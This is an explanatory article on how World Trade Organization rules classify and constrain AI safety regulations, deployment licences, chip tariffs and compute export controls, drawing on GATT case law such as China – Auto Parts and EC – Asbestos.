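# Domestic AI safety rules and compute export controls under world trade law

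## The trade rules and the AI measures they may apply to

World trade law is the set of treaties in which governments limit how they may tax, restrict and regulate one another's goods and services. The World Trade Organization (WTO) administers these treaties and runs the system for settling disputes about them. Governments negotiated the core texts between 1947 and 1994, and none of them mentions artificial intelligence (AI). But their general wording covers AI when it involves something people trade, such as chips, servers or access to a model over the internet. A state that requires developers to pass a safety test, taxes imported chips or blocks chip exports affects trade, and another WTO member may have grounds to complain.

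Whether it has grounds depends heavily on the kind of measure the state has taken and on which treaty applies.

### The WTO and its treaties

The WTO opened in 1995. It grew out of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a treaty that came into force in 1948 and also served as an organisation for nearly fifty years. The WTO's 166 members account for 98 per cent of world trade, according to *World Trade Organization* (2026), a briefing by the US Congressional Research Service. Only members can bring a case, so an AI company or chip maker that objects to a foreign rule has to persuade a government to bring one.

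GATT remains the WTO's main treaty on trade in goods, which for AI mostly means hardware and the materials that go into it. The WTO secretariat's *World Trade Report 2025* (2025), which has no legal authority, lists "AI-enabling" products, from silicon and argon to cleanroom garments, processors and network equipment.

The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services, including data processing, software development and remote consulting. It binds governments more loosely than GATT does. A member must give foreign suppliers market access and the same treatment as domestic suppliers only in the sectors it lists in its schedule of commitments, subject to any limits it sets there. By the WTO's count, 116 members have made commitments on telecommunications, and about 60 per cent have also made them on computer services. A foreign AI supplier may therefore have firm rights in one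 country and few in another.

The WTO agreement closest to AI safety law is the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement). It concerns goods, and it governs technical regulations (compulsory rules about a product), standards (voluntary ones) and the procedures for testing products against either. Such rules must not discriminate or restrict trade more than their aim requires. Governments must also notify draft regulations early enough for other members to comment. The European Union notified its proposed AI Act in 2021, according to the WTO's *Trading with Intelligence* (2024), and members later discussed it in the TBT Committee as a "specific trade concern", a complaint that a government raises in committee without starting a lawsuit.

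These treaties can overlap. A mandatory safety rule for medical scanners that contain AI would have to satisfy both GATT and the TBT Agreement. A rule about a chatbot is harder to classify because WTO members have long disagreed over whether certain digital products are goods or services, and as of 2025 they had not taken up that question for AI systems.

If two governments cannot settle a dispute by talking, a small panel of trade specialists, appointed for that case, establishes the facts and decides whether the measure breaks the rules. Either party, including the winner, may then appeal, but third countries that joined the case may not, according to the University of Oslo's *List of definitions of key terms relevant for the WTO dispute resolution*. Appeals go to the Appellate Body, a standing tribunal with seats for seven members. It may uphold, modify or reverse a panel's legal interpretations,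 as the Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization’s (WTO’s) Appellate Body* describes, but it does not retry the facts. The Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals since 2019, because the United States blocked new appointments. Its earlier rulings are still the main guide to what the treaties mean.

### Most-favoured-nation treatment and national treatment

Most-favoured-nation treatment, one of two duties of equal treatment that recur across the WTO treaties, requires each member to give every other member the best treatment it gives any country. Suppose Brazil charges a 10 per cent duty on servers from Korea and Japan, and then cuts the rate to 5 per cent for Japan alone. Under Article I, as printed in GATT's *The Text of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (1986), Brazil must give Korea the same cut "immediately and unconditionally". The duty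 also applies to exports, since it protects products "originating in or destined for" any member. A state that allows chip sales freely to one country but refuses them to another may therefore be violating Article I.

The most-favoured-nation principle has exceptions, the best known being free trade agreements, and it is under some strain. The Congressional Research Service reports that the US Trade Representative considers it "unsuitable" for the current era, but that 72 per cent of world goods trade still moves on most-favoured-nation tariff terms.

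National treatment is the duty to treat imported products no less favourably than like domestic ones. Like products are those that compete closely enough to be compared when testing for discrimination. The duty applies once a product has cleared customs. Brazil may charge the Korean server a duty at the port, but after that the server must face the same sales taxes and safety rules as a like Brazilian server. Article III:4 of GATT extends national treatment to every law or requirement that affects a product's sale, purchase, transport, distribution or use inside the country.

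A government can breach national treatment with a rule that never mentions origin but in practice weighs more heavily on imports. Trade lawyers call this de facto discrimination, and a neutrally worded AI safety rule can be open to challenge on this ground.

### Three classes of measure on goods

GATT sorts government measures on goods by where and how they act, and each class has its own basic obligation.

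| Class | Typical example | GATT article | Basic obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs duty | A tariff that an importer pays because a product is entering the country | Article II | Charge no more than the maximum rate promised for that product |
| Quantitative restriction | A ban, quota or restrictive licence on imports or exports | Article XI | Do not impose one |
| Internal measure | A sales tax, or a safety rule for products on the market | Article III | Treat imports no less favourably than like domestic products |

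The class matters because the three obligations differ widely in what they permit. A customs duty discriminates against imports by design, and GATT permits it up to a ceiling that each member sets in its schedule of concessions. A tariff with such a ceiling is called a bound tariff. Duties are often well below the ceiling. On the raw materials for AI hardware, the WTO puts the duties governments charge at 3 to 7 per cent on average and the bound rates at 20 to 45 per cent. A country that charges 5 per cent and has bound its rate at 30 per cent could raise its duty sixfold without breaching Article II.

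An internal tax has no such room. If home-made servers bear a sales tax of 5 per cent and like imported servers bear 6, the extra point breaches Article III, because the treaty forbids internal taxes on imports "in excess of" those on like domestic products. On the other hand, Article III sets no limit on how heavy the tax may be. As far as that article goes, a state may tax servers at 50 per cent, or forbid some type of server altogether, provided imports fare no worse than the home product. (The TBT Agreement adds a separate limit for technical regulations, which may not be more restrictive than necessary.)

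The trade rules are strictest about quantitative restrictions. Article XI:1 rules out prohibitions and restrictions "other than duties, taxes or other charges" on both imports and exports, even if domestic producers face a similar limit. A mild quota can therefore be unlawful while a steep tariff on the same product is lawful. The drafters preferred tariffs because traders can see them and governments can negotiate them down.

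The Information Technology Agreement, a side agreement among 82 WTO members that account for about 97 per cent of world trade in IT goods, commits its parties to a bound tariff rate of zero on a long list of products, including semiconductors and computer equipment. The parties, which include the United States, must extend the zero rate to all WTO members. A party that puts any tariff on a chip covered by the agreement therefore breaches Article II, unless an exception applies. Countries outside the agreement have far more freedom to set tariffs, and some keep rates as high as 87 per cent on IT goods.

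A measure that breaches a basic obligation may still be justified under an exception. GATT contains general exceptions, for aims such as protecting human life, and a security exception for action a state considers necessary for its essential security interests in listed circumstances. A government that loses on the basic obligation will usually invoke one of these exceptions.

### Models, weights and compute

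The AI models relevant here are neural networks. A computer trains a network through a long automatic process, adjusting it until it performs well on a large number of examples. Trained models can write text or code, recognise images or control other software. A model's weights are the numbers set by training, which determine how strongly each part of the network influences the others. A large model has billions of weights. The model consists of its weights and a fairly small amount of ordinary program code, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run it.

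Developers let other people use a model in two main ways. Some publish the weights for download, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with its R1 model and OpenAI did with GPT-OSS. Khawam (2026), a contributor to the legal site Lawfare, stresses in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer who does this loses control of the model. Others keep the weights on their own servers and offer access through an application programming interface (API). The customer's software sends requests over the internet and receives only the model's answers, so the developer can refuse a customer or cut one off. A model-access rule, meaning a rule on who may offer, obtain or use an AI model, works quite differently in the two cases.

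Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models, and the chips and data centres that supply it. Training compute is the amount used to produce a model, which engineers count in floating-point operations (single calculations on decimal numbers). The advanced AI chips that supply it are high-end data-centre processors built for AI work. Many were developed from graphics processing units, which first drew images for computer games.

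Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explain why governments that want to control AI so often regulate chips. Data, algorithms and trained models are intangible and easy to copy, whereas chips are physical objects that a seller can withhold, and very few companies can make the best ones. Rules about chips therefore often act at the border, where Articles II and XI apply, while rules about models mostly govern what developers may offer inside a market.

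The division is imprecise because a company can rent time on chips in a foreign data centre and receive the compute without any chip crossing its own border. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives this as the reason for a new US rule of November 2026. The Bureau runs US export controls, and "super intelligence" is its current name for AI.

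### The measures and the two questions

Five kinds of measure serve as the running examples:

- The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, puts duties on companies that offer AI there, such as a duty to keep technical documentation on a general-purpose model, wherever the company is based.
- A deployment licence is official permission that a developer needs before offering an AI system in a market, and Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers how a licensing regime for the weights themselves could respect American free-speech law.
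- A tariff on chips is a charge that the importer owes because the chips come from abroad.
- A US chip export control, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to send advanced chips to foreign data centres that remotely supply significant compute to companies with headquarters in China and certain other countries.
- A state's exclusion of foreign chips is an order that keeps them out of some part of the home market, for instance by telling data centres to buy domestic ones.

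The tariff is a customs duty and the export control is a restriction on exports, but a deployment licence is much harder to classify. A foreign developer who cannot sell without one may regard it as an import ban, while the government that issues it will describe it as a domestic rule that applies to everyone.

The first question for a government that regulates AI is whether another state can challenge its safety rule as protection for domestic firms. The WTO observes that a small number of economies supply much of the world's AI hardware and services, so in most countries a strict rule will fall largely on foreign suppliers even if legislators thought only of safety. A legislature that wanted to shelter a domestic AI industry could write much the same rule and cite safety as the reason, so suspicion of protectionism will be hard to avoid.

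Export controls can harm a foreign buyer at least as much as a tariff or a safety rule, but they are judged differently. Article III compares imported products with domestic products inside a market, and a chip that its own government will not let out of the country is never imported. A complaint against an export control therefore has to rest on other obligations, above all Article XI and the most-favoured-nation rule. Some governments that restrict exports along the AI supply chain have already invoked the security exception in reply to such complaints.

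No WTO dispute had dealt directly with AI-specific regulation by the time of the 2025 World Trade Report. Any answer to either question must rely on the treaty texts and older cases about other products.

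## Customs duty or internal charge: how a payment is classified

A payment that a government collects on an imported product is usually either a customs duty, which may not exceed the bound rate, or an internal charge, which may not exceed the charge on like domestic products. The same 25 per cent charge on foreign servers can therefore be lawful under one classification and unlawful under the other.

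A government with room under its tariff ceilings would like its charges to count as customs duties, while one that has bound its rates at zero, as the parties to the Information Technology Agreement have done for chips, would like them to count as internal charges.

### The wording of Articles II and III

Article II:1(b) covers charges at the border. Its first sentence exempts products listed in a member's schedule, "on their importation into the territory", from "ordinary customs duties in excess of those set forth" in that schedule. Another sentence exempts them from "all other duties or charges of any kind" that a member imposes on importation or in connection with it. Roessler (2010) explains in *India – Additional and Extra-Additional Duties on Imports from the United States* that a member could keep such a charge only by recording it in its schedule at the level it applied on 15 April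 1994, and that no member can add one now. A new import surcharge that is not an ordinary customs duty is therefore unlawful on a bound product, however small it is.

Under Article III:2, products already "imported into the territory" may not bear "internal taxes or other internal charges of any kind in excess of those" applied to like domestic products.

Article II:2(a) lets a member levy "a charge equivalent to an internal tax" when goods are imported, provided the charge complies with Article III:2. If domestic whisky bears an excise tax of 20, customs may charge 20 on foreign whisky as it arrives, on top of the ordinary duty. Under a note to Article III, an internal tax on both imported and domestic products stays internal even if customs officers collect it on the imports at the port.

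The treaty does not define "ordinary customs duties" or "internal", so classifying a payment means asking whether someone owes it because the product entered the country or because of something that happened to the product afterwards. The case law offered little guidance for sixty years, until the Appellate Body addressed the question twice in 2008.

### China – Auto Parts

China had promised to cap its customs duties at about 25 per cent on complete motor vehicles and about 10 per cent on parts. A company could therefore save money by importing a car in pieces and assembling it in China. In 2004 and 2005 China introduced three measures, which it defended as a way to stop companies avoiding the higher duty. The European Communities, the United States and Canada challenged them.

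Under these measures, which the Appellate Body describes in the WTO's *China – Measures Affecting Imports of Automobile Parts* (2008), China charged imported parts at the vehicle rate if the car model they were used in had too much imported content. A model met this test if it had an imported body and engine, an imported body or engine plus three other imported major assemblies (such as the transmission and the brakes), or five imported major assemblies other than the body and engine. China also adopted a threshold for imported parts worth 60 per cent of the car's price, but postponed it until July 2008.

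Once a model crossed any of these thresholds, the carmaker owed 25 per cent on every imported part in it, including parts that had not counted towards the threshold. Under the price rule, the carmaker would owe 59 in duty on a car that sold for 1,000 and contained imported parts worth 590. If the imported parts were worth 600, it would owe 150. This jump gave carmakers a strong reason to buy a few more parts from Chinese suppliers.

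The carmaker assessed each new model before production, registered it with customs, and posted a bond (a financial guarantee) that in practice matched the normal 10 per cent duty. It could then import the parts, build the cars and sell them. It declared and paid the 25 per cent after a government verification centre had reported on the model, a step that took from 30 days to a few years, rather than at the port.

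China argued that the charge was a customs duty on a car imported in parts. International customs rules let officials classify an unassembled article as the finished one, and China wanted to apply them to parts that came in separate shipments. The Appellate Body answered that such rules help to determine the amount of a duty but have no bearing on whether a payment is a duty. That depends on the words "on their importation", which mean that the obligation to pay a customs duty must arise when the product enters the country and because it enters. The obligation to pay an internal charge arises from an event inside the country, such as sale, use, distribution or transport.

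China's charge failed this test fairly clearly. Carmakers owed it, rather than importers in general, and only once they had assembled the car. The rate on a part depended on which other parts went into the same car, so two identical parts from the same container could bear different rates. The Appellate Body also pointed to parts that a carmaker bought from an independent supplier in China. The supplier had already declared them at the border as parts and paid 10 per cent, yet months later the carmaker could owe the 25 per cent charge on them because of the model they ended up in.

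Several facts pointed the other way, and none of them settled the matter:

- The date of payment did not, because customs officers may collect a duty late and an internal tax early.
- The label did not. China's decrees spoke of "customs duties" and "tariff rates", but a state's own vocabulary does not control how WTO law classifies its measures. The aim of preventing avoidance was not conclusive either.
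- The bond did not, because it restricted nobody's use of the parts inside China.
- Collection by customs did not, partly because other ministries also had a role.

The Appellate Body advised caution about giving decisive weight to features that a government wholly controls, since a state could otherwise choose which rule applies through the wording of its measure. Where a measure has features of both a customs duty and an internal charge, a panel has to find its "centre of gravity".

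The classification changes the result for a part worth 100. A carmaker that imported the part itself paid 25 in total. If it bought the part from a supplier that had paid 10 at the port, it could deduct that 10 and pay 15, provided it could prove the earlier payment. Without proof, the charges on the part totaled 35.

| Reading of the 25 per cent charge | Most that China could charge | Excess |
|---|---|---|
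| Customs duty on a vehicle arriving in pieces (China's view) | 25 | None |
| Customs duty on a part (the panel's fallback, in case of reversal on appeal) | 10 | 15 |
| Internal charge (the view that prevailed) | 0, because a like Chinese part paid nothing | 15 or 25 |

The last figure depends on whether the first 10 counts as the normal parts duty. The panel saw no need to decide this, because any amount above zero was too much.

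Under the ruling, a charge on goods that need assembly can still be a customs duty. The panel treated the charge on complete car kits as a customs duty where the carmaker declared the kits and paid the charge at importation. The same would presumably hold for an AI server that arrives as a kit in one shipment and is charged the server rate on entry.

### India – Additional Import Duties

Two months before the Chinese case, the Appellate Body had ruled on charges that India did collect at the border. An "Additional Duty" on imported alcoholic drinks was meant to match the excise taxes that Indian states charged on local drinks. An "Extra-Additional Duty" on imports was meant to match sales taxes, value-added taxes and other local charges. The United States argued that both duties broke India's tariff promises, and India relied on Article II:2(a).

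The panel had required only that a border charge and an internal tax serve the same function. The Appellate Body disagreed and held that "equivalent" also refers to the amount, according to the WTO's published findings. Article II:2(a) does not cover a border charge that exceeds the matching internal tax, so the member must justify the charge under its tariff schedule.

The Appellate Body did not find a breach, however. India had refused to give the panel details of its internal taxes, so nobody could tell whether the border charges were too high. USTR's *Additional and Extra-Additional Duties on Imports from the United States* records that the Extra-Additional Duty would be unlawful only to the extent that it exceeded the local taxes and pushed India above its bound rates. The Appellate Body made no recommendation. It also required both sides to produce evidence, so a government challenging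 a border charge on AI hardware may have to research the other country's domestic taxes to win.

When a border charge exceeds the internal tax it is meant to match, it is still unclear which sentence of Article II:1(b) governs the excess. Suppose a country has bound its tariff at 50, charges an ordinary duty of 20, and adds a border charge of 30 to match an internal tax of only 20. If the excess of 10 counts as an ordinary customs duty, the total duty is 30, which is below the ceiling. If it is one of the "other duties or charges", it is unlawful at any level unless the country recorded it in 1994. The Appellate Body's wording suggests the first, more lenient reading, but that reading is hard to reconcile with the treaty's strict treatment of other charges.

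Roessler points out that in a federal country, a national border charge that stands in for state taxes may not exceed the lowest state tax, because foreign goods are entitled to the best treatment that any domestic product gets. If several American states introduced fees on AI hardware at different rates, the federal government could not charge imports the average rate at the border.

### The US duty on advanced chips

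The main real example in AI is a US duty on advanced chips. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president impose duties after the Commerce Department has investigated how imports affect national security (Council on Foreign Relations, *A Guide to Trump's Section 232 Tariffs, in Maps*). On 14 January 2026, President Trump used it to put a 25 per cent duty on certain advanced computing chips and products containing them, effective the following day (Federal Register, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*, 2026).

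The duty covers very few products. It applies only to chips within two narrow bands of computing performance and memory bandwidth, which include the Nvidia H200 and the AMD MI325X, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Proclamation invoking Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act*. Even these chips are exempt if they are for use in US data centres, repairs, research and development, startups, consumer products, civil industry or the public sector. A data centre here means a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI work. The Commerce Secretary can also exempt other uses that strengthen the American technology supply chain.

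The exemptions cover most of the trade. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the United States imported processing units worth $143.2 billion in the first half of 2026 and collected almost no tariff on them. According to Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, the Commerce Secretary was due to give the president an update on the data-centre market by 1 July, but the department had published nothing by 27 August.

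The duty was still in force as of the latest report, in late November. The United States left semiconductors out of its new tariffs on "overcapacity" because they already fell under Section 232, according to 안 (2026), *반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져*, in the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times.

#### The link to chip sales to China

The exemptions cover most uses inside the United States and none outside it. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, a law firm's note to clients, describes the duty as falling on chips "not intended for use in the United States". An importer owes nothing on a chip that goes into a large American data centre, but owes 25% of the chip's value if it sends the chip abroad instead. Importers can often reclaim a duty when they re-export the goods, a refund known as drawback, but the proclamation rules this out.

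In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the United States received 25 per cent. A 25 per cent duty on the H200, with no refund on re-export, would collect that money on any chip that passed through the United States on its way to China, although the duty's text mentions neither China nor re-export. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government took its share as an import duty.

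Had Washington simply charged 25 per cent for the export licence, neither Article II:1(b) nor Article III:2 would apply, since both concern imports. Article XI:1, the ban on quantitative restrictions, leaves export duties alone. Most-favoured-nation treatment would still apply to the payment, and Article VIII limits export fees that are not really duties to roughly the cost of the service provided. A quarter of the price of a chip is hard to defend as the cost of processing a form. (Restrictions on exporting the same chips raise different issues, which a later section covers.)

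#### Does exemption by later use make the duty internal?

The case for calling this an internal charge rests on its resemblance to the Chinese charge. Two H200s from the same shipment can be charged 25 percent or nothing, depending on what their owners do with them in the United States. The annex to the proclamation does refer to "ordinary customs duty treatment", but similar language in China's decrees did not help China's defense. If rates can vary with events inside the country, a tariff commitment is worth less to the exporter who bargained for it, a concern the Appellate Body raised in 2008.

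The case for a customs duty seems stronger. The proclamation imposes the 25 per cent on goods "entered for consumption", so the obligation arises on entry and because of it. An importer that stores the chips unused still owes the full amount. In China, assembly inside the country created the charge, whereas here a planned use removes a charge that already applies. The charge is most likely to fall on chips that leave the country again, which may never be sold or used in the American market in a way that could have triggered an internal tax. The exemptions also do not depend on using American chips in place of foreign ones, whereas the Chinese thresholds effectively depended on using domestic goods.

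The payment is harder to classify if a company imports chips for a data centre without paying and later diverts them to a use with no exemption. If customs then billed the company, it would owe the money because of something it did inside the country, which suggests an internal charge. The United States could reply that the duty was due on entry and that the company failed to meet the condition for avoiding it. That argument is sound if importers must certify the use when the chips come in, but weaker if officials can reclassify chips years later, whatever the importer intended at the time.

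For the United States, a 25 per cent payment is too high under either classification. If it is a customs duty, the permitted rate on the chips is zero under the Information Technology Agreement. If it is an internal charge, it cannot exceed the charge on like American chips, which the proclamation exempts. Either way, the government would have to rely on an exception, most obviously the one for national security. The classification would matter for a country that copied the measure with a bound rate of 30 per cent, because the payment would be within the limit as a customs duty but still too high as an internal charge.

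Classification may also matter for future US measures. The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026) quotes the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, on a wider chip tariff that companies producing in the United States would not pay. Under that plan, a charge that arises on entry would still look like a customs duty. But if companies had to buy American inputs to qualify for the exemption, a complainant could challenge that condition separately under Article III:4, as the complainants did successfully in the Chinese case.

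### Two hypothetical charges: a safety fee and a compute levy

Suppose a government charges every developer $1 million a year for each AI model it offers, to pay for safety inspections. Assume for now that a model is a good, which is doubtful, and set aside the related debate over customs duties on electronic transmissions. The fee is an internal charge because the developer owes it for offering the model on the market, not for importing it. The developer owes nothing for a foreign model that is imported but never offered, and the fee is the same for domestic and foreign models on sale.

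The fee would still be an internal charge if customs collected it on imported laptops with a model already installed, provided that domestic laptop makers paid it too. If only foreign developers had to pay, the full $1 million would breach Article III:2. If the government required the fee as a condition of entry and charged no matching domestic fee, it would probably be one of the "other" import charges that members can no longer introduce on bound products.

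A complainant could also challenge an equal flat fee. If the fee is $1 million, a home developer that sells 10 million copies pays 10 cents a copy, while a foreign rival that sells 100,000 pays $10. Article III:2 covers charges that products bear "directly or indirectly", so the complainant could argue that the imported copy bears a hundred times as much. The government would answer that it taxes models rather than copies and that a small domestic developer is in the same position. It is unclear who would win, but a fee set as a percentage of sales would avoid the argument.

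Suppose the government charges a set rate for each floating-point operation used in training. The charge does not depend on importation, so it is not a customs duty. It is less clear whether Article III:2 applies. Roessler distinguishes taxes on products, which the GATT rules on internal taxes cover, from taxes on producers, such as income tax or an energy tax that raises their costs. A levy on a developer's total training compute looks like a tax on the producer, while a levy on each chip in use looks more like a tax on the chip. The Appellate Body included "use" among the events that can trigger an internal charge.

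If the levy is on chips, the rate per operation should be the same whoever made them. A performance threshold would bring back the risk of discriminating against imports. The American proclamation shows that officials can define a performance band narrowly enough to cover very few models, and a levy that started just above the best domestic chip would fall only on imports. The dispute would then be about whether the slower domestic chip and the faster foreign one are like products.

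Home developers would probably complain that models trained abroad escape the levy, and ask for an equal charge on those models when they are imported. Article II:2(a) may not allow this. The provision extends to a tax on an article "from which the imported product has been manufactured or produced", but computation is not obviously an article that goes into a model in the way that grain goes into whisky. In Roessler's view, a government also may not offset a tax on producers at the border. If the levy is such a tax, then on his view the equalising charge is a new import charge, which Article II forbids on bound products, and the government would need one of GATT's general exceptions to keep it.

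## Import ban or internal rule: how licences and prohibitions are classified

Governments that regulate AI for safety will mostly use bans and licensing requirements, which can be hard to classify under trade law. Suppose customs officers turn back a shipment of foreign medical scanners because their AI software has no safety licence. The exporter would call this an import ban, which Article XI:1 prohibits. The government would call it a domestic rule that officers happened to enforce at the port, and Article III allows even a very strict domestic rule if domestically made scanners need the same licence.

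The answer decides whether the complainant must show that foreign scanners fare worse than domestic ones, or only that the rule restricts imports.

### The note on enforcement at the border

Ad Article III, an interpretative note to the treaty, gives a partial answer. A tax or regulation that "applies to an imported product and to the like domestic product" is still treated as internal under Article III even if officials collect or enforce it on the imported product "at the time or point of importation".

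Negotiators added the note at the Havana conference of 1947–48, according to the WTO's *Article III National Treatment on Internal Taxation and Regulation*, a guide to how GATT members applied the article. They had in mind excise taxes that customs collects for convenience, and "mixing" regulations, which require manufacturers to use certain products in fixed proportions.

Even an import licence can fall outside Article XI. In 1955 a GATT working party examined the tobacco import licences issued by Haiti's state tobacco monopoly. Haiti declared that the licences only enforced its internal rules on quantities and did not limit imports any further. On that basis, the working party concluded that Article XI did not apply. It considered the internal rules under Article III and the import control under one of GATT's general exceptions.

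Where the note does not apply, Article XI:1 covers much more than outright bans. *Quantitative restrictions*, by the Indian law firm Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan, explains that a "restriction" can be any limiting condition on imports and need not involve a number. Automatic import licensing, where everyone who applies gets the licence, does not count as a restriction.

A GATT panel described a limit to Article XI:1 in 1984. Canada had approved foreign investments based on written promises to buy Canadian goods. The panel distinguished rules on the "importation" of products, which belong to Article XI:1, from rules on "imported products", which belong to Article III. A promise to buy Canadian goods reduces imports, but it does not stop anyone from importing. The panel reasoned that if Article XI:1 covered every internal rule that reduces demand for imports, Article III would be partly superfluous.

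### A general ban and an import ban

From 1 January 1997, a single French decree prohibited making, processing, selling and importing asbestos, with temporary exceptions for some products that had no safer substitute. Canada, which exported asbestos, argued that the decree contained two separate measures, a sales ban covered by Article III:4 and an import ban covered by Article XI:1.

In *EC – Asbestos*, Canada argued that France's import ban could not apply to domestic asbestos, because nobody imports domestic asbestos, and that the sales ban also fell only on imports, because France no longer mined or produced the material. The panel, whose report the WTO published in 2000, rejected both arguments. It found that the note to GATT Article III does not require the same measure for foreign and domestic products, and that both sets of rules kept asbestos off the French market. It also found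 that French production had ended because of the decree.

Canada also objected that France's reasons for enforcing the ban at the border were not administrative. The panel replied that importers are better off if officials stop a banned product at the port than after it has reached a warehouse. It placed the whole ban under Article III:4. It did not decide whether Article XI:1 could also apply, because Canada had not properly made that claim.

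Brazil refused import licences for retreaded tyres (worn tyres with a new tread) but let domestic companies go on selling their own. It also fined people 400 reais for each imported retread they brought in, sold, transported or stored. USTR's *Measures Affecting Imports of Retreaded Tyres* records that the panel found both the refusal of licences and the fines inconsistent with Article XI:1. A law of the state of Rio Grande do Sul that treated imported retreads worse than domestic ones fell under Article III:4.

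The fines applied to selling and storing tyres inside the country, but the panel still saw them as "limiting conditions in relation to the importation" of the tyres. A government therefore cannot turn an import ban into an internal rule by fining sellers and warehouses instead of blocking the goods at the border.

### Import permission with conditions attached

In *India – Autos* a single scheme was treated as both an import restriction and an internal rule. From 1997 a carmaker that wanted a licence to import cars in kit form had to sign a contract with the Indian government. The contract required it to buy 50 per cent of its components locally by the third year and 70 per cent by the fifth. It also had to match the value of its imports to that of its exports, so a company that exported $30 million of cars and parts could import $30 million of kits and components.

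The panel put the local-purchase promise under Article III:4 because it gave carmakers a reason to choose Indian parts over foreign parts already on the market. It put the balancing promise under Article XI:1 because that promise capped imports. The panel found that the balancing promise also breached Article III:4 in one respect. If a carmaker bought a kit inside India that someone else had imported, the purchase counted towards the carmaker's cap, which put foreign kits at a disadvantage on resale.

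India's procedural defences failed. The companies had signed voluntarily, but a promise a company makes to obtain an advantage from the government is still a "requirement". India abolished the import licences in April 2001, but the contracts remained binding. It appealed, then withdrew the appeal. Kyle Bagwell and Alan Sykes, in *India – Measures Affecting the Automotive Sector*, regard both promises as clear violations and think the case did little to settle the boundary between Articles III and XI.

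Argentina made import permission depend on commitments that served its aims of replacing imports with local products and eliminating trade deficits. Conconi and Schepel, in *Argentina–Import Measures*, describe the conditions as largely ad hoc decisions by officials, based on vague policy guidelines and without legal basis. The breach of Article XI:1 was so plain that they call it the least interesting legal feature of the dispute. The complainants' main difficulty was proving what the measure was. The WTO Appellate Body's report, *Argentina* (2015), discusses at length how to establish that an unwritten measure exists, and 23 specific instances that the European Union had cited.

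Argentina also made importers file an advance sworn declaration. It argued that the declaration was a customs formality, which GATT regulates separately in Article VIII, and so could not also be a restriction under Article XI:1. According to Mondaq's *WTO Appellate Body Rules Against Argentine Import Requirements*, the Appellate Body held that the two articles apply together. In January 2015 it upheld the panel's finding against the declaration (USTR, *WTO Appellate Body Affirms U.S. Victory in Trade Enforcement Dispute*, 2015).

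### Three questions

No panel has written the test down in this form, but the rulings fit three questions:

1. Does the rule also bind like domestic products, with the same result? If so, it is internal, even if customs enforces it.
2. If the rule binds only imports, does it limit their entry or their treatment afterwards? A limit on entry falls under Article XI:1, and worse treatment afterwards falls under Article III:4. A penalty on selling the product that merely backs up an import ban goes with the ban.
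3. Does the border check demand anything that the internal rule does not? The extra demand is a separate import restriction, even if the rest of the rule is internal.

### Four versions of an AI licence

Some governments already require something close to a deployment licence. Under China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market, but this is not strictly a licence, because developers carry out many of the assessments themselves. Several American senators favoured a general licence for all advanced AI in 2023, but it is still a proposal.

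A household robot with an AI model installed is a useful example because it is a physical product, which avoids the question of whether a model supplied online counts as a good.

**A rule that every robot needs a licence before deployment** is an internal rule under the note. Article III still governs if customs holds back an unlicensed foreign robot, and it makes no difference that most of the robots on sale are foreign. Article III also applies if the government runs a separate procedure for foreign applicants. In 1989, a GATT panel applied Article III:4 to special American proceedings against imports suspected of infringing US patents, even though these differed from the court proceedings against domestic goods. The separate procedure matters when deciding whether foreign robots get worse treatment.

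**Only foreign robots need a licence.** The note does not apply, because no domestic robot is subject to the rule. If the importer needs the licence to bring the robot in, Article XI:1 applies. If the robot may enter but nobody may sell it without a licence, Article III:4 fits best, although the Brazilian fines suggest that a complainant should plead both. The choice makes little practical difference, since the licence is very likely to breach either article. A 1992 panel on Canadian beer left the same choice open because Canada was not relying on any exception available only under Article XI.

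When a robot needs a licence before it clears customs, whether the requirement is an import restriction or an internal rule depends on what domestic manufacturers must do. If they need the same licence before they sell, customs officials are only enforcing a common rule at the border, much as Haiti described its tobacco licences.

Small differences between the internal rule and the border rule can still create an import restriction. Suppose a domestic laboratory may build and test an unlicensed robot as long as it does not sell it, but customs refuses every unlicensed robot, including those imported for testing. The border rule then blocks robots that the internal rule allows, and a complainant could challenge that difference under Article XI:1. An exemption for research imports would remove the problem.

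An official can grant or refuse the licence, and there are no published criteria. If only importers need the licence, the case looks like Argentina's, and calling the licence a formality would not help the government.

A challenge is harder if domestic manufacturers face the same unpredictable official. The rule is then internal, because classification under the note to Article III depends on whom a rule binds, not on how much discretion officials have. The complainant must show worse treatment, which older GATT rulings make difficult before any applications have been refused. Panels held that a law which merely allows officials to discriminate does not itself breach Article III, but a law that requires them to discriminate does, even before it takes effect. In 1987, for example, a panel agreed to examine a claim by Canada and the European Economic Community against an American tax on imported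 chemicals that was not due to start until 1989. WTO tribunals have since applied the distinction between allowing and requiring discrimination less rigidly, but a complainant would still want a record of foreign applicants who waited longer or were refused more often.

Failing to publish the criteria may itself breach GATT Article X, which requires governments to publish their trade rules. Japan made that claim against Argentina, but the panel saw no need to rule on it.

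### Compute rules inside the country

Rules on compute within a country's own territory are at very different stages:

| Rule | In law | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre licensing | Planning and power permits in most countries; in Singapore, an application process for new capacity | A safety licence for data centres that run highly capable AI, which Microsoft suggested in 2023 |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Sanctions laws that forbid dealings with listed persons | A US Commerce Department rule of January 2024 on identifying foreign customers; a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 |
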